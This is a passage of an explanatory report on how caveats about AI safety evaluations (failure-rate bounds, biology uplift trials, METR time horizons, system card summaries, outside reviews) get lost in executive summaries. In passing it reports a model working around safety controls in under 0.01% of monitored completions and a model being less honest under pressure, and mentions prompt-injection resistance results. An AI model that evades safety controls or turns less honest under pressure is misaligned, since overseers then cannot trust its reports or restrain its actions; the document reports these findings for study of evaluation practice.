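Thresholds can also change. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold from models that could "significantly help threat actors" to models that could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. An executive who read only the card could easily compare the new verdict with older ones without realizing that the threshold had become harder to reach.

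### No failures in 60 trials

Suppose a tester sends a model 60 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The measured failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 5%, which would mean about 50,000 failures in a million such requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass this test with no failures 55% of the time.

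The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

The bound is also too low if the trials resemble one another. A tester might write six requests and send each ten times. If the model always answers a given request the same way, the 60 trials provide only as much information as six, and the bound rises to 39%.

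When a model has no failures in 60 trials, the result can easily become "The model does not fail" in a briefing. That claim covers every future use of the model, but the tester observed only 60 trials. A careful summarizer could write "No failures in 60 trials", which is about as short and lets the reader work out an upper bound on the failure rate.

Some failures are too rare for a 60-trial test to detect reliably. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. At a rate of 0.01%, 60 trials would have a 0.6% chance of producing even one case.

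### Who writes the report and who decides

Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, the team that tested a model for dangerous capabilities summarized its findings in a report, and a separate internal team wrote a critique of the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, received both documents and decided which level of safeguards to apply. Anthropic describes this process in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

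The company now also publishes risk reports that cover several models, and it updates them in its system cards as new models come out. The August 2026 report has a section on changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports, and another in which Claude reviews the assessment. Outside testers also contribute to the launch decision, according to the Mythos 5.1 card. In the card's summary, Anthropic writes "we judge", a phrase that doesn't identify who made the judgement or indicate whether anyone disagreed.

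The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a similar route. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group considers whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process.

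OpenAI's and Anthropic's processes both involve uncertainty absorption. OpenAI's leaders can act on a recommendation without reading the test results, and in 2025 Anthropic's leaders relied on a report by the team that had run the tests. Anthropic's leaders also had criticism from a second team, which gave them some protection because it could restore a caveat that the first team had left out.

Nobody outside these companies can see how much of this material the leaders read, because the briefings and discussions are mostly unpublished. A public summary is an imperfect substitute because it also has to serve customers, regulators and critics. Its authors may express more or less uncertainty than they would in a private memo.

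Outsiders can still judge whether a decision follows from the published evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down". Columbia's engineers similarly accepted the conclusion about the foam but still wanted photographs.

### Four successes against five

AI companies test whether their models could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could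 use the internet but not AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The wording of this result differs between the body of the paper and its abstract.

| Part of the paper | Wording |
|---|---|
| Results | "Risk Ratio 0.79, 95% CI 0.24–2.62" |
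| Discussion | "underpowered to detect significant effects due to unexpectedly low completion rates" |
| Abstract, on the main outcome | "no significant difference in the primary endpoint of workflow completion" |
| Abstract, conclusion | "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Without AI, 6.6% of people succeeded, so the interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 2% to 17%. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been higher than that of the group without AI.

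The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

Suppose an executive thinks AI is equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds, and then learns only that the difference was not significant. That result would occur about 95% of the time if AI had no effect and 64% of the time if it doubled the odds. The executive should therefore raise the probability of no effect from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64), or about 60%. An executive who takes "no significant difference" to mean "no important difference" will be far too sure of that conclusion. "Significant" was a poor word on the Columbia slide because of the same ambiguity.

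"Did not substantially increase" accurately describes these participants, but many readers will take it as a finding about what AI can do. The interval does not rule out a substantial increase.

Hong and colleagues preserve a good deal of uncertainty in their abstract. They report that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they estimate from pooled data a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also report probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people progress through the steps of each task. An executive who hears only the main outcome will miss the evidence in the rest of the abstract that AI may have helped a little.

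The date of the models survived best, because "Mid-2025" is in the title and anyone who cites the paper repeats it. Other limits of scope appear only in the body. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, never had to carry out the whole project. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, so they may not have used its full ability. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, which is what someone setting safeguards would most want to know.

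### From METR's tests to the launch announcement

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that greatly accelerate AI research. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. The summary then cites outside testing, and METR's own account of that testing appears in the body of the card.

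| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| METR's account, in the body of the card | "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" |
| Opening summary of the card | "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination" |
| Launch announcement | "It was tested before release by external evaluators" |

The summary is accurate. METR had asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, a question close to the company's own. But METR called its evaluation preliminary, and findings can be consistent with a judgement without being strong enough to test it. An executive who reads only the summary could reasonably think METR had confirmed the company's verdict, although METR explicitly said it had not set out to do this.

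Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes a weaker claim because it mentions the outside testing without giving a result. Some readers will still take the mention as a sign of approval.

The announcement sounds more certain than the card about prompt injection, the kind of attack in the hijacking example. In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 did "similarly or better" compared with Opus 5 on every test it reports. The announcement's opening paragraph on safety simply calls the model "more resistant". That paragraph also omits the card's finding that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. Those tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so the omission may matter less than it appears to.

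The paragraph contains a caveat about the company's alignment testing, "though it still has limits", but doesn't name the limits, so the caveat could hardly change anyone's decision.

Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it did not cross the relevant threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputed. If the company's threshold is still a twofold acceleration, 1.9 falls just short of it, but much of METR's range lies above it. "Below the threshold" and "too close to call" would both be defensible summaries of that estimate, but they would lead to very different discussions among executives.

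### The hedge on biology

Anthropic also changed how it worded its judgements on CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, over the summer of 2026. In June, in the card summary for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. On 1 September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 and added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." Both are strong examples of caveats surviving because they appeared in the part of the card that most people read.

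Three weeks later, the summary for Opus 5.5 had no such hedge. Anthropic explained that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses "we considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model". The judgement about Opus 5.5 thus relied partly on the earlier one, which the company had held with some uncertainty, though the word "disqualifying" makes it sound settled. This resembles the telephone effect, except that the summarizers were also applying the earlier conclusion to a new model. However, the company said it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as below CB-2, which is a little more cautious than saying that it was.

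The verdict "not CB-2" conveys none of the detailed evidence on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the body of the card on an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which does not necessarily mean the model was weak. An executive planning safeguards for the next model would want to know how quickly the figures were rising.

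### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of "very low" for Fable 5. On 1 September, the summary for Mythos 5.1 changed the rating to "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

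Here a summary made a company's growing doubt more visible, but it expressed lower confidence in the evidence as a higher risk. Without the explanation, readers can't tell whether the risk rose or the company became less sure of its evidence. In the Opus 5.5 summary of 22 September, the company wrote that the risk "remains" low and referred readers to its August report. Someone who read only that summary would not learn that the rating had recently been "very low".

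In the August report, Anthropic puts its probability words in the headings, so they also appear in the table of contents. One main claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. According to the headings, two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", so the overall claim is stronger than what any single line of evidence supports.

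That can be legitimate. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 50%, and that a line of evidence rated "unlikely" would by itself lower it to 20% and one rated "somewhat unlikely" to 30%. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply:

1/4 × 1/4 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 0.011,

which is a chance of about 1%. But if all four depend on one assumption, such as that models behave the same in tests as in use, together they may be worth little more than the best one alone, and the chance stays near 20%. These percentages are invented, but a one-line summary of the real claim will almost certainly leave out how far the lines of evidence overlap.

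### Time horizons

METR also measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long people take to do each task in a set, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about 11 times the lower bound. METR gave the interval in the same sentence as the estimate, but the estimate alone is easier to repeat, and a figure stated to the minute looks precise. A better summary for an executive would be "between about 2 and 20 hours."

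People also repeat these estimates without intervals. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, a forum user called tdko reported METR's estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, without intervals, and described the 80% figure as seemingly strong evidence against a forecast of ever-faster progress. Including both success rates was useful, because a chart or slide with room for only one tends to show the 50% figure. For GPT-5, that figure is more than five times the 80% figure, and an executive who reads "can do two-hour tasks" may not realize that the model would fail half of them.

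In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizon estimates with a new set of tasks. Although the models had not changed, the estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR's new estimate of the long-run doubling time fell within the old interval. METR explained that the interval describes how estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas many of the tasks were the same in both versions. The estimates were therefore more likely to agree than the interval would suggest, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation.

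Outside critics have raised further caveats. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions about the pace of AI from just 14 samples. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The fitted curve put its time horizon at 59 minutes, even though it completed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, adds that METR's method doesn't account for variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. The reanalysis acknowledges that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats the human completion times as known.

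### What model documentation omits

These examples can't show how often caveats go missing, and most come from one company. Surveys of many models are broader, but they mostly check whether documents include basic details about a test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page from ISED, recommends that evaluators state why they made a test, what it measures and which contexts the results apply to. Public records usually contain much less. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined records of 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, then checked each for the minimum information needed to repeat the test.

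At least one necessary detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature setting for 93.9%. For tests of models working as agents, the records never included the plan or the limits of the evaluation. These details affect how to interpret a score. For example, a model that reaches the length limit before finishing an answer will look less capable than it is.

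Developers and outsiders both reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. Outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details, while developers supplied none. Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully each benchmark's documentation covered 28 items, including the benchmark's known limitations, and found a median of 10.7%.

Scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one source. Safety benchmarks were less likely than others to have the developer as their only source (0.8%, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents).

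When several parties reported a score, they often disagreed, but a summarizer could choose between two different rates of disagreement. In the introduction, Reuel and colleagues write that scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups of results from several organizations. In the body, they write that the share was 7.2% among all the pairings with more than one source. Both figures are correct for what they count, but the introduction gives only the higher one. (The abstract also mentions 10 interviews, while the body describes 12.) Their check doesn't account for sampling error, so chance could explain some of the disagreements.

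The figure of zero for developers also needs a caveat, because Reuel and colleagues gathered the records from evaluation software, leaderboards and contributors. The records might therefore omit a temperature setting that a developer gave only on page 180 of a system card. The survey shows that such details seldom appear alongside scores, which matters to anyone who compares models from a table, but it doesn't prove that developers never published them.

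Academic papers have similar gaps. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) reports an audit of 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems built around language models. Of these papers, 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked records of the systems' intermediate steps.

### The developers' side

Developers have to leave most of their findings out of a summary. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The Mythos 5.1 card has more than 200 pages, including a four-page executive summary. Publishing more detail might not help executives, since few would read it.

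Security is another reason for leaving things out. Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions and included a section on their scope. A company that described exactly where its model fails at weapons work would be telling attackers which parts they need other help with. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of releasing it. But readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a caveat that would have changed their view, so they have to trust the company or an outside reviewer who has seen the full text.

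The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which runs the Evaluation Cards project, treats a missing detail as a claim the developer deliberately did not make, rather than as an error. This is fair to developers who don't claim what they haven't established, but it may be too generous when a summary encourages readers to assume the missing claim is true.

Some summaries give unwelcome findings a prominent place. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that Anthropic used the executive summary of the 244-page card to flag what it called the "most concerning" trend in the model's training. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 summary that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also describes one difference in accuracy as "within error bars" and one finding about monitoring as "weak evidence".

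Shorter public versions tend to give only the decision. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic states in one sentence that it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and deployed it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. It refers readers to the full card for the complete results.

Developers also correct their own restatements. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic made a commitment about "all future frontier models" more capable than that one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the commitment but left out "frontier", so the promise appeared to cover more models than it did. Anthropic restored the word on 10 February 2026 and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

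## Ways to keep caveats in a short document

When a company corrects a summary after publishing it, as Anthropic did with the word "frontier", the correction does not reach people who have already read the first version, so it is better to include the caveat from the start. People have proposed fixed wordings, templates, and rules about who writes a summary and who checks it. Researchers have tested only some of these, mostly on health workers and members of the public.

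### GRADE in medicine

A systematic review, which pools the studies on a medical question, can run to hundreds of pages, and most doctors will read only the summary. Many groups that write reviews and guidelines, including the World Health Organization and the research network Cochrane, therefore rate their evidence with the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. This rating is separate from the size of the effect.

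Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts with "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, if their results disagree, if they concern different patients or treatments from the ones in question, if there is too little data, or if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

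Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, tie a form of words to each rating.

| Certainty of the evidence | Wording for a drug that seems to reduce deaths |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces deaths |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces deaths |
| Low | The drug may reduce deaths |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on deaths |

An editor who cuts "may" to save space has changed the rating, and anyone can detect this by comparing the sentence with the table.

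The system would have changed the abstract of the biology trial in which four novices with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The abstract concluded that AI "did not substantially increase" completion. The trial was randomized, so its evidence starts at "high", but the interval for the main outcome was very wide, which could justify lowering the rating by two levels. A reader asking about today's models would lower it again, because the trial used models from mid-2025. The prescribed sentence would then be that the evidence is very uncertain about the effect of AI on completing the tasks.

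A weakness of GRADE is that it uses "may" and "probably" to express how good the evidence is, while the surveys of probability words show that readers can take them as probabilities. Someone might read "the drug may reduce deaths" as a 40% chance, even though the reviewers never estimated one.

A summary-of-findings table reduces this problem by including the rating itself. The table has a row for each important outcome, usually no more than seven. Each row gives the risk with and without the treatment, the number of people studied and the certainty of the evidence. Footnotes explain why reviewers lowered a rating. Reviewers are supposed to choose outcomes by their importance to patients, so a serious harm gets a row even if the evidence about it is poor. A similar table for the hijacking tests would have had one row for web pages and another for email, so whoever made the slide would have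 seen the email result too.

### Whether readers understand the tables

*Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval of key information* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports an experiment in which people at a Cochrane meeting received a review with or without a summary-of-findings table. Of those with the table, 93% correctly answered one question about the results and 87% correctly answered another, compared with 44% and 11% of those without it. Those with the table also found the key information in about 90 seconds instead of four minutes. But only 33 people took part, and they already knew this kind of document well.

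*Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger trial that compared two layouts of the table among 290 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers. The new layout added the difference in risk and a column that said in plain words what happens. On a question about the certainty of the evidence for an effect, the share of correct answers was 62 percentage points higher with the new layout, although both layouts printed the rating. On three of the seven questions, participants did about equally well with either layout. The trial supports Tufte's general point that layout can hide a caveat from qualified readers, though nobody made a similar controlled comparison for the Columbia slide.

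In *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public improved understanding and accessibility of information*, Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015) tested a new format for plain-language summaries with members of the public. With the new format, 53% of readers understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% with the old one.

These trials measured understanding rather than memory, so they give little idea of what a manager would repeat at a meeting the next day. None of them tested executives, who probably know about as much about the subject as the public but are about as motivated to read carefully as the professionals.

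### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Analysts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect readers to trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read short texts about figures such as the unemployment rate. Some saw the figure alone, and others saw it with either a numerical range or a verbal statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

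People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. Trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly with the verbal statement. One plausible reason is that readers of a vague statement learn that the figure may be wrong but not by how much, so they have to imagine the size of the error.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found a similar pattern in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants who received advice before making forecasts. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. Receiving advice before a forecast is closer to an executive's position than reading the news is, though the participants were forecasting things like sports results and had no history with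 the adviser.

Admitting that the evidence is poor does reduce trust. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about eye protection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less than people told nothing about its quality. People told that it was high quality responded much like those told nothing.

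A summary should say when its evidence is weak, because readers should trust weak evidence less. The experiment suggests that readers assume the evidence is high quality when a summary doesn't rate it, so omitting the rating misleads them mainly when the findings are weak.

A hedged message may also persuade fewer people. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed uncertainties. British participants found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. A product manager seeking approval for a launch might reasonably conclude that caveats will reduce support, even if readers still trust the document.

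### Templates for AI evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on AI evaluations, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. The checklist covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The paper also recommends that evaluators state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

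Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). Limitations had the highest average of any item, at 1.30. Eighteen reports mentioned limitations, though ten of them did so only minimally. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. Readers could therefore usually learn that an evaluation had limits, but seldom how much time the evaluators had.

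The checklist also asks reports to state when their results would go out of date, and none of the 20 did. An expiry condition such as "valid for English-language markets only" is meant for cases where somebody reuses a slide a year later to argue for a launch in Brazil, so it would have to be on the slide to work.

In its guidance, ISED asks evaluators to report caveats, conflicts of interest and, in almost all cases, confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87% may be no better. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that rigid rules could encourage gaming.

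These templates differ in whether they put the limits where an executive will see them.

| Template | What it asks for | Where the limits go |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE summary-of-findings table | A certainty rating for every outcome | In the summary itself, beside each result |
| Audit Cards | Limitations of the whole evaluation, and an executive summary | The checklist treats these as separate items |
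| ISED's guidance | Caveats, intervals and conflicts of interest | Not specified |
| Evaluation Cards | The main caveat of each benchmark | On a short "At a glance" card |

Only GRADE attaches the limits to each result in the summary. An evaluator could satisfy the Audit Cards checklist with ten pages of limitations in the body and none in the executive summary. This matters because policymakers, who are short of time and technical background, often read evaluation reports only at a high level, according to some of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed.

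The Evaluation Cards project, which catalogues AI test results, puts a caveat on a short card, but the caveat is about the benchmark in general, not a particular model's score. Its guide for policymakers also offers sentences that readers can safely repeat, such as one giving the share of a model's results that are fully documented and the share that came from independent evaluators. This is sensible because people who retell a finding often reuse its phrases. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these AI templates help readers understand the uncertainty better.

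### Changing who writes and who signs

Having the original analyst approve the final summary may not prevent exaggeration. Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial, but researchers usually approve press releases about their own work, and many of the British releases that Sumner and colleagues examined still exaggerated the findings.

Caveats may be lost partly because people who approve a text check whether they could defend each sentence. The analyst in the hijacking example could have signed every document up to the slide on that basis. It would be better to ask the analyst what an executive is likely to believe after reading the summary, and whether that belief is true. When a NASA manager asked Columbia's engineers only whether they agreed with the conclusion, they said yes, and he learned nothing about their doubts.

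Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested a stronger intervention, in which researchers edited the summary themselves. Nine British press offices let them make randomly assigned edits to 312 press releases before sending them out. One kind of edit added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories based on releases assigned to include one and in 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

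The press offices did not always use the assigned wording, however. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they actually contained, 20% of news stories included the caveat if the release did, and none included it if the release did not. This comparison is not randomized, and press offices that accepted the caveat may also have handled the story differently in other ways. Releases with the edits received about as much coverage as those without. The trial suggests that a caveat left out of the first summary will rarely appear in the next, but most stories dropped it even when the release included it.

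There is better evidence for having every summarizer work from the full report. In the experiment with medical abstracts, summaries written directly from the abstract stated the conclusion correctly far more often than equally short summaries written at the end of a chain of rewrites. In the calculation with four fairly careful rewriters, a caveat would be about twice as likely to reach the executive if the last rewriter worked from the original, though a very short summary might still leave it out.

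Reading the original report takes time, because a director's assistant who used to read one page now has to read eighty. A language model can read all eighty at every stage, and instructing it to preserve the original's level of certainty helps somewhat but doesn't prevent every change. Access to the original isn't enough either, since whoever made the hijacking slide went back to the technical report and used it to find a more impressive number.

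Amazon replaced slides with prose memos of up to six pages, which everyone reads in silence at the start of a meeting. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, has argued that writing in full sentences forces people to think more clearly. No controlled comparison shows that memos preserve caveats better than slides do. The silent reading may matter more than the prose, because it ensures that the decision-makers have seen the text. Columbia's managers met without the engineers' slides and relied on a spoken summary, so a better-written document would not have helped them unless they had read it.

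### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer who can see the evidence can find lost caveats that readers of the summary would not suspect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, which it summarized by saying that none of them believed the model met the relevant threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) compared that summary with the survey's questions and with Anthropic's account of the answers.

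The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% counted as not believing it. Five of the 16 participants first gave another answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

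The survey also asked staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher given "modest" improvements to the software around it. The risk report left out "modest", so their answers seemed to cover larger improvements as well. Readers could have noticed the omission only if they had the original questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. It based its agreement partly on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, which dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. Both came out in May, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

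In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed more uncertainty. It gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

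The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but omitted the most important caveat. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers' contracts affect what they can tell the public. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report or redact parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under similar terms on their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal report, and nothing in their review was redacted either.

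The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

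In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Because METR had greater access, Anthropic had more to redact. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had informed METR best, to avoid releasing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

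This is uncertainty absorption by contract, since readers get METR's conclusion but can check little of the evidence. METR did include its own uncertainty in the conclusion. By Brinsa's account, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR also puts a redaction statement near the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the statement is directly above the executive summary. That placement kept the statement with the summary when METR posted the summary by itself on Substack.

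### One result at three lengths

Suppose a company will release a new model without an extra filter if its failure rate on dangerous requests is below 1%. The company tests the model on 60 different requests, all written in English by its own staff, and the model refuses every one. The launch is in English-speaking countries. The caveat that could change the decision is the size of the test, because a model with a failure rate of about 5% could also refuse all 60 requests.

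| Length | Wording |
|---|---|
| Paragraph | "The model refused all 60 dangerous requests we sent it. That is too few to show that it meets the 1% limit for release, because a model that failed 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing. We need about 300 trials without a failure to support a rate below 1%. Our own staff wrote the requests, all in English." |
| Slide | "0 failures in 60 trials. Too few to show we meet the 1% limit. Need 240 more." |
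| One sentence | "It hasn't failed yet, but 60 trials can't show that it meets our 1% limit." |

The slide leaves out the language of the requests and who wrote them. It also leaves out the 5%, which an executive doesn't need in order to see that the test was too small. The spoken sentence leaves out the extra 240 trials, but anyone who hears it will probably ask how many would be enough.

In all three versions the caveat is part of the main statement. Deleting the bracketed text from "No failures (60 trials)" leaves a complete statement with no caveat. Removing the caveat from the spoken version leaves "It hasn't failed yet", which at least gives people a reason to ask a question. Putting the caveat in the main statement may make it last longer, but this is a guess that an experiment could easily test.

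Which caveat to keep depends on the decision. If the limit were 10%, the size of the test would no longer matter, because even the 5% bound would be well within it. If the company also planned to launch in Brazil, the sentence should be "It passed in English, but we haven't tested Portuguese."

The extra trials also need a caveat, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The team should therefore tell the executive before the test what it will do if it sees one or two failures.

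### Disclaimers that nobody reads

A common objection to including caveats is that they pile up until nobody reads them, and then protect only the author. The evidence for the first part is strong. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked online software shoppers and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Participants in the international trial of the IPCC's probability words also seldom opened the table of definitions, although the researchers had asked them what those words meant.

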